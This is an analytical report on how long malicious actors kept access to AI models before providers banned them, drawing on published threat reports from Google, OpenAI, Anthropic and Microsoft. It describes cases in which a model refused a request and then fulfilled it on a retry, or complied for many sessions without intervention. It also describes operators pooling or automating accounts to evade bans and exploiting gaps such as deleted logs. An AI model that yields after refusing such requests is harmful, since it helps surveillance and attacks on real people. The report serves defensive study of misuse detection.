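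Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), published the same day, refers to attackers' "current use" of language models, so at least some of the activity was probably recent. ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022, so a group that used nothing else had access for less than fifteen months. But OpenAI wrote of its "services", which could include the API that developers were able to use before ChatGPT existed, so some groups may have had access for longer.

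It is also unclear what led to the bans. OpenAI credited "collaboration and information sharing with Microsoft" without saying which company first noticed the activity. Microsoft, which already knew these groups, may have given OpenAI email or IP addresses to search for, or OpenAI may have noticed odd accounts and asked Microsoft who was behind them. OpenAI also listed limiting a user's access as a possible response, so a group might have had reduced access for a while before losing its accounts.

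### What Google writes about disabled accounts

*Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025), Google's first instalment, mainly found that attackers used Gemini to work faster and did not gain new capabilities from it, according to summaries in later instalments. Google Threat Intelligence Group updated the report in November 2025, and two more instalments followed within about six months.

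| Published | Period covered | State-linked actors named | Wording on their access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2025 | Not stated exactly; updates the January report | Iran: TEMP.Zagros, APT42. North Korea: UNC1069, UNC4899. China: APT41. Russia: APT28, which used another company's service | Google disabled the accounts or "assets" of each Gemini user except APT41, for which it has no such sentence |
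| 12 February 2026 | October to December 2025 | China: Temp.HEX, APT31, UNC795, APT41. Iran: APT42. North Korea: UNC2970 | Google disabled "the assets associated with this activity", repeated for each actor |
| 11 May 2026 | Since the February report | China: UNC2814, APT27, UNC6201, UNC5673. North Korea: APT45 | A general statement that Google disables malicious accounts |

APT stands for advanced persistent threat, a common label for government hacking groups. Google uses UNC for clusters of activity that it hasn't merged into a named group.

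The repeated sentence in the February instalment shows only that Google acted before it published. A group that used Gemini on 1 October 2025 could have lost access at any time from that day to 12 February, 134 days later. "Assets" is also vague. Elsewhere in the same instalment, Google Threat Intelligence Group writes of disabling "projects and accounts", so "assets" may cover anything from one login to a set of API keys. The November wording is sometimes more exact. After describing how UNC1069 researched cryptocurrency and tried to write code to steal it, Google wrote that it had disabled "this account", in the singular.

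The three instalments give a dated period of Gemini use for only one state-linked group, APT41. Google Threat Intelligence Group observed it getting help with code "throughout August 2025", including code for a tool that controls hacked computers. If the use ran from the beginning of the month to the end, it lasted at least 30 days. It could have started earlier, and the report does not show when it stopped. Google's general commitment to disabling attackers' accounts probably applied here, but any ban could have come as late as 5 November, 96 days after the start of August.

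It's also unclear whether analysts watched APT41 during August or found the activity in the logs afterwards, so the month could be mostly response time or mostly detection lag.

Google Threat Intelligence Group gives no dates for UNC795's activity, but reports that UNC795 used Gemini "multiple days a week" to fix code and do research for its break-ins. At that frequency, UNC795 probably had access for at least several weeks. Its requests triggered safety systems, and Gemini did not build the prohibited tools it asked for. Google doesn't say whether those refusals came early or late, or whether they led anyone to review the account.

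For two other actors, the order of events is known but not the dates. UNC6418, which Google hasn't linked to any government, used Gemini to look for email addresses and login details. "Shortly after", Google saw it target all of those accounts in a phishing campaign. Temp.HEX compiled information on people in Pakistan and soon afterwards included similar targets in a campaign. Only a reader who had received one of UNC6418's emails, and knew who had sent it, could work out the latest date for the research behind it.

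Google gave more detail about speed in a case that it didn't link to any state. Someone had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts, apparently to copy its reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that Google's systems recognised this "in real time" and reduced the risk. That suggests a very short detection lag, but the time in use is unknown because Google doesn't say whether or when it cut the user off.

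Google Threat Intelligence Group's May 2026 report draws on Mandiant's work with hacked organisations as well as activity on Gemini, which makes it harder than in earlier reports to tell whose model an attacker was using. APT27 used Gemini to develop software for managing what was probably a network of relay devices, which hide where an attack comes from. APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and test exploits. Google doesn't name the model APT45 used, and would have had no account to close if it belonged to another company.

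Two of the Chinese groups in the May instalment were also trying to reduce the effect of individual bans. UNC6201 attempted to automate the opening of premium accounts, and UNC5673 pooled accounts from several providers. This way, a group could keep its access for months even if no single account lasted more than a few days. The dates of one ban would then be a poor guide to how long the group had access, as with the Chinese dating-app studio that kept changing accounts.

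### When a group appears more than once

APT41 appears in both the November and the February instalments. Its August activity and its later activity, sometime between October and December, were at least a month apart. If it had Gemini throughout, its access lasted at least 61 days, from 1 August to 1 October, and possibly 152 days or more. If Google closed the accounts in September and the group opened new ones, it had two shorter periods of access. Different people may also have been involved, because APT41 is a name for a set of operators whom analysts have grouped together, and one may have started using Gemini just as another stopped. In February, Google described the activity only as "likely associated" with the group, so the attribution could also be wrong.

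The evidence for a return is better in the case of APT42, because Google had written by 5 November 2025 that it had disabled the group's accounts, and Google Threat Intelligence Group named the group again in February. The February instalment covers activity from 1 October, so the two overlap by about five weeks and some of the same use might appear in both. But Google described phishing texts and a tool for searching personal data in November, and research on business contacts and the development of new malware in February. This difference makes it more likely that the group returned, or that Google had missed some of its accounts the first time, than that Google described the same case twice.

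Temp.HEX appears by name only in February, but Google Threat Intelligence Group noted in May that UNC5673 has "notable overlaps" with it. These overlaps could mean shared tools, servers or targets. Google still treats the two as separate, so its reports don't support combining their activity into one continuous run.

Companies also use different names for the same group. Forest Blizzard, whose accounts OpenAI had closed by February 2024, is the group that Google calls APT28. Its malware used Qwen through Hugging Face in June 2025, so the group was still using AI sixteen months later. This doesn't show whether it had regained access to OpenAI's models. Repeated mentions of a group are good evidence that a company is still tracking it, but without dates for the accounts they don't show that the group had access all along.

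### A study of 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It is the only study Anthropic has published that is large enough to avoid the problems of single cases. The accounts belonged to attackers of all kinds, not only state-linked ones, and Anthropic found them through automated safeguards and its own investigations.

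The team summarized what each account had done and matched the techniques in each summary to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. This produced 13,873 observations. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding separate scores for the threat posed by the user, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. They added these scores because multiplying them would have given zero to someone who built working malware but had no known victim.

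About 33.5 per cent of the accounts scored as medium risk or higher in the first six months, and 56.1 per cent did in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise, but they think attackers were increasingly using Claude inside networks they had already broken into. Its use to find valid accounts inside a victim's systems increased by 8.9 per cent, for example, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6 per cent.

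The study doesn't give the length of time that any of the 832 accounts had been in use before the ban, or an average. This matters for its main result because an attacker whose account stays open for longer has more time to progress from writing malware to using it in a victim's network, which goes with higher scores. If Anthropic had become slower at banning people, the share of high-risk accounts could have gone up even if attackers hadn't changed their behaviour. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year, which counts against this explanation, since one might expect that number to grow if accounts were lasting longer. But the number of techniques is a crude measure of how long an account was in use.

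The 832 accounts probably lasted longer than the average banned account. Anthropic selected them from that year's bans because it had enough detail to map what the users had done, and an account that an automated check closed after one prompt would leave almost nothing to map. A published median lifetime would need a caveat about this selection.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) describes GTG-1002 as an espionage campaign that the company "disrupted in November 2025". But Anthropic had finished the bans by about 25 September and published the case in November. A reader who relied on this summary would date the bans at least five weeks too late.

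### Surveillance in China, Iran and Mali

Between January and July 2026, Anthropic disrupted the surveillance operations described in its September 2026 report. It gives the month of the ban for only one of them, the commercial platform linked to S2T. The others could have lost access at any time from 1 January to 31 July, so the report came out between 41 and 252 days after they were banned. Anthropic doesn't say when any of the users began using its models.

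Several of the Chinese operations followed a daily routine, which suggests sustained use. GTG-14020 produced dossiers and daily digests on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists, Falun Gong and Taiwan's Presbyterian Church. GTG-14022, probably a government contractor, used Claude to turn from 15 to more than 30 foreign news articles a day into briefings for officials. It also kept numbered versions of a manual for this work, so the work probably went on long enough for someone to revise the instructions. GTG-14010's attempt to recruit informants with access to Uyghur fighters in Syria was a "multi-day" operation, but that length covers only one task, since the same user also spied on Uyghur journalists and wrote bids for surveillance contracts.

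GTG-14021 is a cluster of three operations tied to local police and state security in China. A cyber police unit monitored online opinion, a police academy student drew up a list of ten citizens to "control", and a state security bureau had Claude write daily briefings on dissidents abroad. Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards had worked unevenly. In one operation, Claude refused a request but fulfilled it when the user tried again, and in another it "complied across many sessions without intervention".

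Anthropic doesn't say which operation it meant, but the bureau's daily briefings fit best. If each briefing took one session, "many" sessions would mean a couple of weeks or more, but that is only a guess because a user can open many sessions in a day. The admission is better evidence that at least part of the time in use was detection lag, because unless investigators were already watching, the user did prohibited work repeatedly before anyone at Anthropic noticed.

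Some of the bureau's requests could be dated more firmly if Anthropic had said which events they concerned. The bureau asked for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and for details of Oslo Freedom Forum screenings. The organisers know when these events took place, and anyone scouting a march would normally ask about it beforehand.

Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two linked units in Iran, which it calls GTG-34007 and associates with paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One unit analysed 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other built a browser extension that collected people's identities from social networks. The organisation behind the first unit claimed to have watched and profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. That year covers all of its surveillance work, and its staff could have started using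 Claude near the end of the year or after it.

Another Iranian user, GTG-30006, was developing malware and a phishing site. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the user kept access and built a program in later sessions that recorded keystrokes and took screenshots. Anthropic doesn't say whether any of the refusals prompted the investigation. If the first refusal had reached an investigator, the detection lag might have been short and the response time long.

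The Malian case, GTG-50027, shows that the timing of a ban can matter more than the length of use. A consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. It was designed to cover the country's three mobile operators, which have about 25 million SIM cards between them. The platform runs on the service's own computers with its own AI models. Anthropic writes that the ban disrupted the consultant's development work but not the use of the platform. A ban before the software was ready might have stopped it, but after delivery it would have made little difference whether the ban came a month or a year later. Anthropic does not give the date of the ban or of the delivery.

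### Why a provider might leave out the dates

None of the companies explains in these reports why it leaves out the dates. Guru and colleagues come closest, saying that they anonymised their data so that readers couldn't identify the users. That is a reason to withhold details of individual accounts, but it wouldn't rule out publishing an average or a range for all 832.

Protecting detection methods is a plausible reason for withholding dates, but it applies more to some dates than others. A banned user already knows when they sent their first prompt and when the account stopped working, so they would learn nothing new from the dates of the onset and the ban. They could learn more from the date of the first signal. If a group knew that a company had become suspicious on 3 March, it could look up what it did on 2 March and avoid doing it again. Other attackers could use the onset and ban dates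 to learn, for example, which kinds of work had lasted nine months without a ban. Giving only the month would probably reduce that risk without removing it.

A provider may also need to protect its partners, because the date of a tip can suggest who sent it, especially if only one security firm was investigating the group at the time. The date might also reveal that the firm had access to one of the group's servers. Police may ask a provider not to publish dates while an investigation is open. These concerns also apply mostly to the date of the first signal.

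Sometimes the company may not know when a group's access began. It may have deleted the oldest prompts, as Microsoft's 30-day limit would require, or it may keep finding older accounts that belong to the same group. It could still publish a lower bound, such as "since at least January".

Companies may also leave out dates because a long period of use makes them look slow. Google mentioned timing when its systems had recognised an attack in real time, and a company might be less eager to publish a lag of six months. But one example is weak evidence of a motive, and Anthropic did report that the campaign against Vietnam lasted nine months.

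Without dates, outsiders can't tell whether a provider is getting faster at banning malicious users, or compare one provider with another. Possible victims also need dates to know which months of their logs to search for signs of an attack, such as the domain of a server that TEMP.Zagros used to control its malware. The group exposed that domain in a script it gave Gemini, and Google Threat Intelligence Group used the mistake to disrupt the wider campaign. Dates matter even more when searching for IP addresses, because these pass from one customer to another, and a match from the wrong month may point to somebody who had nothing to do with the attack.

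## Operators who came back after a ban

A banned user loses their account with the provider but still has their websites, social media accounts, staff, clients and any saved text, and can open a new account or go to another company. Nimmo and colleagues found that large scam centres very often try to start again after a disruption, with some changes in behaviour. The length of access therefore depends on whether we measure it for the account or the person.

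### Accounts, clusters and operators

A cluster is a set of accounts that a provider has linked in an investigation. The operator is the person or organisation that controls the accounts, and may have run several clusters over the years.

Suppose a provider bans an operator's account after 20 days of use. Five days later, the operator opens a new account and uses it for 40 days before the provider bans that one too. The accounts lasted an average of 30 days, but the operator had 60 days of access over a span of 65 days. The account lifetimes show how quickly the provider caught each account, but their total is the measure of how much opportunity the operator had.

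Counts by cluster depend on whether investigators recognise a returning operator. For example, investigators who recognise the operator can report one cluster with 60 days of access, while those who don't will report two unrelated clusters of 20 and 40 days. A provider that gets better at recognising returning operators could therefore publish longer access times even if the operators' behaviour hadn't changed.

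The example also assumes that the operator had no other account during the 5 days away. If the provider had missed one, access would have continued for all 65 days despite the ban.

### One person, 29 accounts

One person in Bangladesh's Gaibandha District, whom Anthropic calls GTG-54006, used 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news in Bengali. The stories supported the Awami League, the party that lost power in the July 2024 uprising. The operator intended to use them in livestreams aimed at rural viewers.

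Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 false stories and 1,500 image prompts. The operator's program requested these in batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts, so each total comes to 100 batches, or between three and four per account. The program could have run 100 batches in a day or two, or taken more than three months at one batch a day. Anthropic calls the operation "sustained", which suggests more than a day or two, but gives no date for its start, the first signal or the ban, which came between December 2025 and August 2026.

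It's also unclear how much the accounts overlapped. If each one lasted five days, the operator could have had access for 5 days (all the accounts at once) or 145 days (one after another without a break). The average account lifetime therefore doesn't show how long the operator had access.

New YouTube videos after the ban wouldn't show whether the operator had come back, because the operator scheduled videos well in advance and they could have kept appearing for weeks or months. Anthropic expects this person to try again and has built detections to catch any new accounts.

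An average of the lifetimes of banned accounts would count this one person 29 times. The 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied may also belong to far fewer people. The difference between the number of accounts and the number of people is probably even larger in campaigns to copy a company's models. OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week in such campaigns and attributes some of the attempts to DeepSeek and to people linked to Moonshot, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026).

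Sometimes many people depend on one operator. In May 2026, Anthropic banned a platform for life-science researchers, but its operator was back within days. A researcher who used the platform every week might have noticed only a short outage. If we stop counting at the May ban, we leave out all the access after the operator's return. Counting by operator includes that access and makes the ban a gap of a few days, though nobody has dated when the operator's access began.

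### Two operations in OpenAI's reports

OpenAI has reported more than once on two influence operations, Stop News and Storm-2035. Stop News came from Russia and looked like the work of a marketing company. Storm-2035, named by Microsoft, was an Iranian operation with many websites and fake social media personas.

| Operation | Published | Time since its previous report | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|---|
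| Stop News | 9 October 2024 | – | First ban |
| Stop News | 7 October 2025 | 363 days | Renewed use and a new ban |
| Storm-2035 | 16 August 2024 | – | First ban |
| Storm-2035 | 9 October 2024 | 54 days | The August ban again |
| Storm-2035 | February 2025 | About four months | A ban on five accounts, possibly after a return |
| Storm-2035 | June 2025 | About four months | Renewed use and a new ban |

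OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) covers both operations. Its date comes from the company's announcement, *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024). OpenAI's web pages for the other case studies, like the Stop News page of October 2025, are dated the first of the month, so only the month is reliable.

### Stop News

OpenAI began its first investigation of Stop News after reviewing Meta's threat report for the second quarter of 2024. Meta can't have published that report before July, so if it was OpenAI's first sign of the operation, OpenAI banned the accounts at most 100 days later.

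The only month OpenAI gives for the first period of use is August 2024, when the operation posted tweets with text and images from OpenAI's models. The use may have started well before then. Meta had already removed the operation's accounts from Facebook and Instagram, but OpenAI couldn't verify whether its models had written any of the posts there.

A year later, OpenAI reported banning a new set of accounts whose operators were writing for websites that posed as the same African and British news outlets as before. OpenAI thought the operators were trying to continue after the earlier disruptions. It didn't say how it found the new accounts or when they were first active.

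A TikTok channel linked to the operation showed an AI-generated newsreader praising Russia in January 2025 and again in June. The operators used ChatGPT to write scripts for some videos on this channel and others, but OpenAI doesn't identify the January video as one of them, and another company's model probably produced the newsreader. The January video therefore proves only that the channel was running by then.

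If ChatGPT wrote the January script, the operators had returned within about six months of losing their old accounts. They would have kept access for at least 151 days, assuming the new ban came in the quarter before the October report. But if they returned in the summer, they may have had only a few weeks of access. The 363-day gap between the reports doesn't show which happened.

The operation seems to have continued between the bans, whether or not it was using ChatGPT. In a report whose file name is dated 12 June 2025, VIGINUM, a French agency that investigates foreign influence operations online, found that the operation's use of AI-generated images had "fallen drastically" after Meta and OpenAI published their reports. OpenAI saw the same change in the accounts it banned that year, which mostly produced text. The first round of bans and publicity may have changed how the operators worked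 without stopping them.

OpenAI reports how many followers the operation's main X account had in August 2025, so it was looking into the return by the end of that month, at least 37 days before it published the case. The ban could have come before or after OpenAI checked the X account.

Counting by operator is also awkward here because the operators did commercial work. In 2024 they used OpenAI's models to write the welcome page for the website of a renovation company in St Petersburg, and in 2025 they produced advertisements for unlicensed online gambling. Their accounts, like the Russian drone team's, may have been in ordinary use before the misuse began.

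### Storm-2035

OpenAI dated its first ban of Storm-2035 more precisely than most. In *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024), published on Friday 16 August, it said it had found and closed the accounts "this week". Its investigation used information about the operation that Microsoft had published the week before. If OpenAI first learned of the operation from Microsoft, it closed the accounts within 11 days.

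At least one user was still on ChatGPT between Microsoft's report and the ban. This person asked for an article arguing that Microsoft's exposure of the operation proved Iranian cyber operations had more impact than Russian or Chinese ones. OpenAI didn't find the article online, so no outsider could have dated this use.

The request appears in OpenAI's *Operation "STORM-2035"* (2024), a case study from the October report that covers the August ban again and describes no new one. The case study adds that Meta had linked the operation's Instagram account to an Iranian network that Meta disrupted in December 2022. People from that network had therefore probably returned to Instagram before OpenAI banned them from ChatGPT. ChatGPT had only just opened to the public when Meta disrupted the network, and nothing suggests that they were using it then.

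OpenAI's *Iranian influence nexus* (2025) covers the next bans, of five accounts used to write articles and tweets for websites and X accounts, most of which outside analysts had linked to Storm-2035. The operation generated content praising Bashar al-Assad as his government in Syria collapsed. The government fell on 8 December 2024, so at least one of the five users probably had access by then, no more than 118 days after the August ban.

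These five users may never have been banned before. The websites they wrote for were not among the five that OpenAI listed in August, and Storm-2035 had sites in Arabic, French, Spanish and English. Some may have been working on another part of the operation all along, using accounts that OpenAI hadn't found. Some used ChatGPT more often for language-teaching materials than for propaganda, so they may have opened their accounts before the misuse began.

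One of the five accounts also generated articles for an International Union of Virtual Media (IUVM) website. OpenAI had already banned accounts linked to IUVM, in a case it reported in May 2024 (*IUVM*, 2024). OpenAI thought the shared account might indicate a relationship between the two operations, or at least between the people running them.

The last case is clearer. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) describes the activity as "recidivist" and links it to the operation the company first disrupted in August 2024. The users wrote comments about a dozen at a time, and accounts posing as residents of the United States, Britain, Ireland and Venezuela posted them on X. One comment mentions the "Liberation Day" tariffs, which Donald Trump announced on 2 April 2025, so the operators had access on or after that date. OpenAI banned them by the end of June.

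The operation used ChatGPT over a period of at least 229 days, counting from the last possible date for the August ban to the tariff announcement. If we treat IUVM and Storm-2035 as one operator, we can count from the end of May 2024, and the minimum rises to 306 days.

We don't know on how many of those days the operators had access. They could have had it for a small share of the time if they lost all their accounts at each ban and needed weeks to replace them, or for the whole time if OpenAI missed some accounts at each ban.

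### Returns under a new name

OpenAI identified Stop News and Storm-2035 as repeat cases because it could connect the new accounts to the old operations. One X account in the Tech and Tariffs operation posted images of the Philippine president that accounts from Nine—emdash Line had shared earlier, but OpenAI judged this overlap insufficient to link the two operations. If the same people ran both, they may have been back on ChatGPT within months of the 2025 ban, and OpenAI's reports count one returning operator as two new ones.

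OpenAI also used new names for the operations of October 2026, calling the Russian one Dark Clark and the Iranian one Bogus Bylines. CNA reported that OpenAI didn't disclose how many accounts the operations used or identify who was ultimately behind them. Outsiders therefore can't calculate an average account lifetime or check whether the operators had been banned before.

The scam cases have the same problem. If any of the Cambodian networks shared managers or workers, counting each network as a new case would hide the return of banned operators.

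### From one company to another

GTG-54004 was a single user who had Claude write political posts for Kenya, in batches of 50, made to look like comments from ordinary citizens. Anthropic found this user through a tip from OpenAI about "recidivist activity" on OpenAI's platform. OpenAI had apparently banned the operator before and then seen them return. If so, they had at least two periods of access to ChatGPT, in addition to their access to Claude.

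Anthropic doesn't date the tip, the start of the use or the ban, and says only that the use took place "across several sessions". It's therefore unclear whether the operator went to Claude after losing access to ChatGPT or had been using both from the start, which affects the total time they had access. For example, 40 days on ChatGPT and 30 on Claude would add up to 70 days if one followed the other, but only 40 if the Claude period fell entirely within the ChatGPT period.

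A similar uncertainty applies to A2Z, an influence operation from OpenAI's October 2024 report. A year later, Nimmo and colleagues linked the people behind it to an operation that Anthropic had exposed in March 2025. According to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), this suggested that the actor was using both companies' tools. OpenAI made the connection using details Anthropic had published, but both companies had already disrupted the activity by then, so the sharing helped identify a repeat user but did not shorten the access.

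An earlier tip can shorten an operator's total access. Suppose the operator in the worked example spent the last 40 days of access with a second company. If the first company had shared what it knew on the day it banned the operator, the second company would have had 5 days to prepare. In the best case, it would have stopped the operator at sign-up, cutting total access from 60 days to 20. If the tip had arrived 10 days after the operator started using the second company's models, and that company had taken 5 days to act, the total would have been 35 days.

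A tip could not have removed the original 20 days, because companies have nothing to share until someone notices the operator. A company that receives a tip still has to find the right account and check that it belongs to the same person, which may be slow if the operator has since changed the details given in the tip.

Private tips can be faster than published reports. In the scam cases, messaging platforms sent leads directly to OpenAI. Meta's quarterly report led OpenAI to the Stop News operation, but a quarterly report may describe activity that is several months old. Microsoft's public report on Storm-2035 seems to have led to action much sooner, since OpenAI closed the accounts within 11 days.

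Sharing tips with other providers works only when one of them can close the operator's account. It can't cut off operators who run a model on their own computers, as the Malian intelligence service does.

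## What the cases together say about typical time in use

The published cases are enough to set a minimum time in use for hacking, but not to give a typical figure for malicious users in general. The table below covers the cases in which two dates, or a duration the provider states, put a lower or upper bound on the time in use. It omits GTG-1002 because the ten days reported for that group put a limit only on the response time.

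The operators in GTG-10007, a hacking case from Anthropic's September 2026 report, spoke Chinese and probably lived in Changsha, and two of them were undergraduates. They used Claude to search for unknown flaws in security products around the clock, and one of their automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. If that workflow ran all month, the group had access for at least about 30 days.

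| Case | Actor type | Provider | Earliest known use | Ban | Lower bound (days) | Upper bound (days) | Trigger | Source of the dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contagious Interview | Hacking, state-linked | Anthropic | | 22 October 2024 | 0 | 0 | Automated check | Provider |
| Campaign against Vietnam | Hacking, espionage | Anthropic | By November 2024 | | 270 | | Threat hunting | Provider |
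| APT41 | Hacking, state-linked | Google | August 2025 | | 30 | | | Provider |
| GTG-10007 | Hacking, espionage | Anthropic | | December 2025 to August 2026 | 30 | | | Provider |
| Storm-2139 | Hacking, criminal | Microsoft | 26 July 2024 | After 17 September 2024 | 53 | | Stolen key that Microsoft noticed | Court complaint |
| GTG-2002 | Hacking, criminal | Anthropic | About July 2025 | By August 2025 | 30 | | Threat hunting | Provider |
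| Mexican government data | Hacking, unknown | Anthropic | 21 to 31 December 2025 | 1 to 25 February 2026 | 32 | 66 | Probably a tip | Outside researchers, press |
| GTG-50014 (ShinyHunters) | Hacking, criminal | Anthropic | | December 2025 to August 2026 | 21 | | | Provider |
| GTG-50020 (attacks on AI companies) | Hacking, criminal | Anthropic | | December 2025 to August 2026 | 4 | | | Provider |
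| GTG-50029 | Hacking, activist | Anthropic | Spring 2026 | By August 2026 | 30 | | | Provider |
| GTG-54002 (French agency) | Influence | Anthropic | 11 September 2025 | December 2025 to August 2026 | 81 | | Internal investigation | Published articles |
| Former Sputnik Moldova editor | Influence | Anthropic | September 2025 | December 2025 to August 2026 | 64 | | Internal detection | Election date |
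| User linked to Chinese law enforcement | Influence | OpenAI | Mid-October 2025 | By 25 February 2026 | 14 | | | Prompts |
| Trolling Stone | Influence | OpenAI | 26 October 2025 | By 25 February 2026 | 8 | 330 | | Posts, news of an arrest |
| GTG-15001 (dating apps) | Scam | Anthropic | April 2026 | April to August 2026 | 14 | | | Provider |
| GTG-27005 (drone swarm) | Weapons | Anthropic | Mid-May 2026 | By 31 August 2026 | | 108 | Internal investigation | Provider |
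| Avian influenza researcher | Biology | Anthropic | | May to August 2026 | 21 | | | Provider |

These figures count a month as 30 days and "several weeks" as 21. Some of the bounds are less certain than they look. The bounds of 81 and 64 days are correct only if Claude was already helping with the articles and claims used to date those two cases. For the attack in Mexico, the 32-day bound assumes that Anthropic acted after hearing from Gambit Security, and the 66-day bound assumes that the attacker started no earlier than 21 December. The upper bound for Trolling Stone covers only its work on the Rudnev case.

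Averaging these figures would be a mistake, because an operation with a lower bound of 21 days could have lasted 21 days or 200. The median is safer. Ten of the 17 cases involve hacking, and in seven of those ten the attackers had the model for about a month or longer. Filling in the missing dates could only lengthen those seven, so the median for the ten cases must be at least about 30 days. It could be far higher, because only two of the ten have an upper bound, which is too few to set an upper limit on the median.

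The other types have too few cases for even this much. The four influence operations have lower bounds between 8 and 81 days, and the two highest are the ones that depend on an assumption about Claude. There is only one scam, one weapons project and one biology project.

Anthropic's counts of illicit distillation would add several more lower bounds, the shortest being 14 days for DeepSeek. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba from May to July 2026, so that activity lasted at least a month if it began by the end of May and was still going in July. But these campaigns fit the table poorly because a group of accounts can be banned while the user behind them keeps access through others. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool, and its access barely paused.

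### What triggered the investigations

Anthropic's September 2026 report contains 44 cases, if each of the seven labs in the distillation section counts as one. For 30 of them, Anthropic doesn't say how it first learned of the activity.

| Area | Internal detection or investigation | Tip | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Influence operations | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Surveillance | 0 | 0 | 10 |
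| Conventional weapons | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Biology | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Scams | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Distillation | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 12 | 2 | 30 |

A case that says only "we identified" or "we discovered" counts as having no stated trigger, since Anthropic could have written either phrase after a tip or an automated alert. The differences between areas probably have more to do with how Anthropic wrote up the cases than with how it found them. In the introduction to the influence section, Anthropic promises that each case will explain how it found the activity, and all nine do. It makes no such promise in the sections on hacking and surveillance, and none of those 16 cases has a stated trigger.

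The 12 internal cases are also mixed. In the chikungunya case, the first signal was clearly a classifier blocking a request. Two influence cases came from "internal detections". For the other nine, Anthropic mentions only its investigations, some of which may have begun with a lead from another company that Anthropic preferred not to name. The count of two tips among the 14 stated triggers is therefore a minimum.

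The published cases do not show whether operations found through outside tips lasted longer than those providers found themselves. Tipped operations might have lasted longer, because a tip suggests that the provider's own detectors had missed something. But Anthropic gives neither a start date nor a ban date for its two tipped cases, the radio operation in Bangui and the Kenyan political posts. The only tipped case with both a minimum and a maximum duration is the Mexican one, probably found through a tip, where the attacker had access for 32 to 66 days. Anthropic's threat hunters found two cases that lasted at least 30 and at least 270 days. Three cases are too few to support a conclusion, particularly when one of the two found internally may have lasted several times longer than the tipped one. A fair comparison would need dates for a larger number of similar operations, some found through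 tips and some not.

### Which cases reach the public

Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable or new, and cases chosen this way probably lasted longer than the ones companies leave out. An operator with three months of access can break into more companies or publish more articles than one with three days, which gives investigators more to describe. Length doesn't matter in every case, though, and a plan for an autonomous drone swarm would have been worth reporting after a week.

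Published cases include almost no instant bans, which also makes the typical time in use look longer than it is. Contagious Interview is the only case in the table with no use, and it was probably worth publishing only because its operators were North Korean hackers. Suppose a company bans 900 accounts on the day they open and another 100 after an average of 60 days. The average over all 1,000 accounts is 6 days, but if the company writes only about the 100, its readers will see an average of 60 days.

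Leaving out undetected operations has the opposite effect, making malicious use look shorter than it is. Someone who has run scams with a chatbot since 2024 without being noticed may have been using it for longer than anyone in the table.

How a company searches also affects whether it finds long or short projects. While studying biological misuse, Anthropic reviewed 30 days of Claude use linked to institutions of states it considers adversaries. It counted about 35 separate research projects, mostly ordinary civilian work. A search like this finds projects active during the period it covers, so it is more likely to find a long project than a short one.

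The size of this effect can be worked out for a simple case. Suppose that every day one operation starts that will last 10 days and another starts that will last 100. The average length of all operations is 55 days. On any one day, however, 10 of the short operations are running and 100 of the long ones. An investigator who found everything active on that day, and later learned how long each operation would have lasted, would calculate

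(10 × 10 + 100 × 100) ÷ 110 ≈ 92 days.

The investigator has missed nothing that was running that day, and the average is still 37 days too high.

A longer sweep reduces the error. Over 30 days, the investigator would find 39 short operations (the 30 that start during the sweep and 9 that were already running) and 129 long ones. The average length of all 168 is about 79 days, still well above the true average of 55.

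The result changes again if the company bans every account on the day of the one-day sweep. The short operations will have been running for between 1 and 10 days and the long ones for between 1 and 100, so the average time in use is only about 46 days. The same sweep can therefore give a figure that is too high if one counts how long the operations would have lasted without the ban, or too low if one counts how long they had lasted when it came.

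### Deleted logs and accounts left open

If a provider stores prompts for at most 30 days, as Azure does, an investigator who opened the logs at the end of a nine-month campaign could read only about the last month of it. The provider might then report the campaign as a month of misuse, so deleted logs can make cases look shorter than they were.

Some customers use services that retain no data. A hospital or law firm may have a good privacy reason for this, but if one of its accounts is misused, it may be impossible to tell when the misuse began. The platform that gave life scientists access to Claude from unsupported regions used a zero data retention service, and Anthropic says the platform did so to hide the content. After the ban in May 2026, the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners with the same kind of arrangement. Anthropic now considers data retention necessary to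 offer advanced biology capabilities safely.

Other records can fill part of the gap. A provider may still know when the customer opened the account, how many requests it sent and what it paid. Request counts and payments can show when use rose sharply, but an account's age doesn't show how long the misuse lasted, as with the Russian drone team. Providers may also save prompts once they suspect something. Anthropic counted Alibaba's exchanges over three months and described a hacking campaign that lasted nine months, so it must have had some information on activity more than 30 days old.

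Victims of hacking have the same trouble with their records. BRICKSTORM is a backdoor that spies install on network equipment, where ordinary security software can't run. In the cases that Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers, the intruders had been inside for an average of 393 days. Companies commonly keep logs for 90 days, so in an average case the break-in happened about 300 days before the oldest surviving entry. Kutscher (2026), announcing these findings in *M-Trends 2026*, warned that such companies can't see how the intruders got in or how much they reached. An AI provider that deletes prompts after a month would lose even more of the record.

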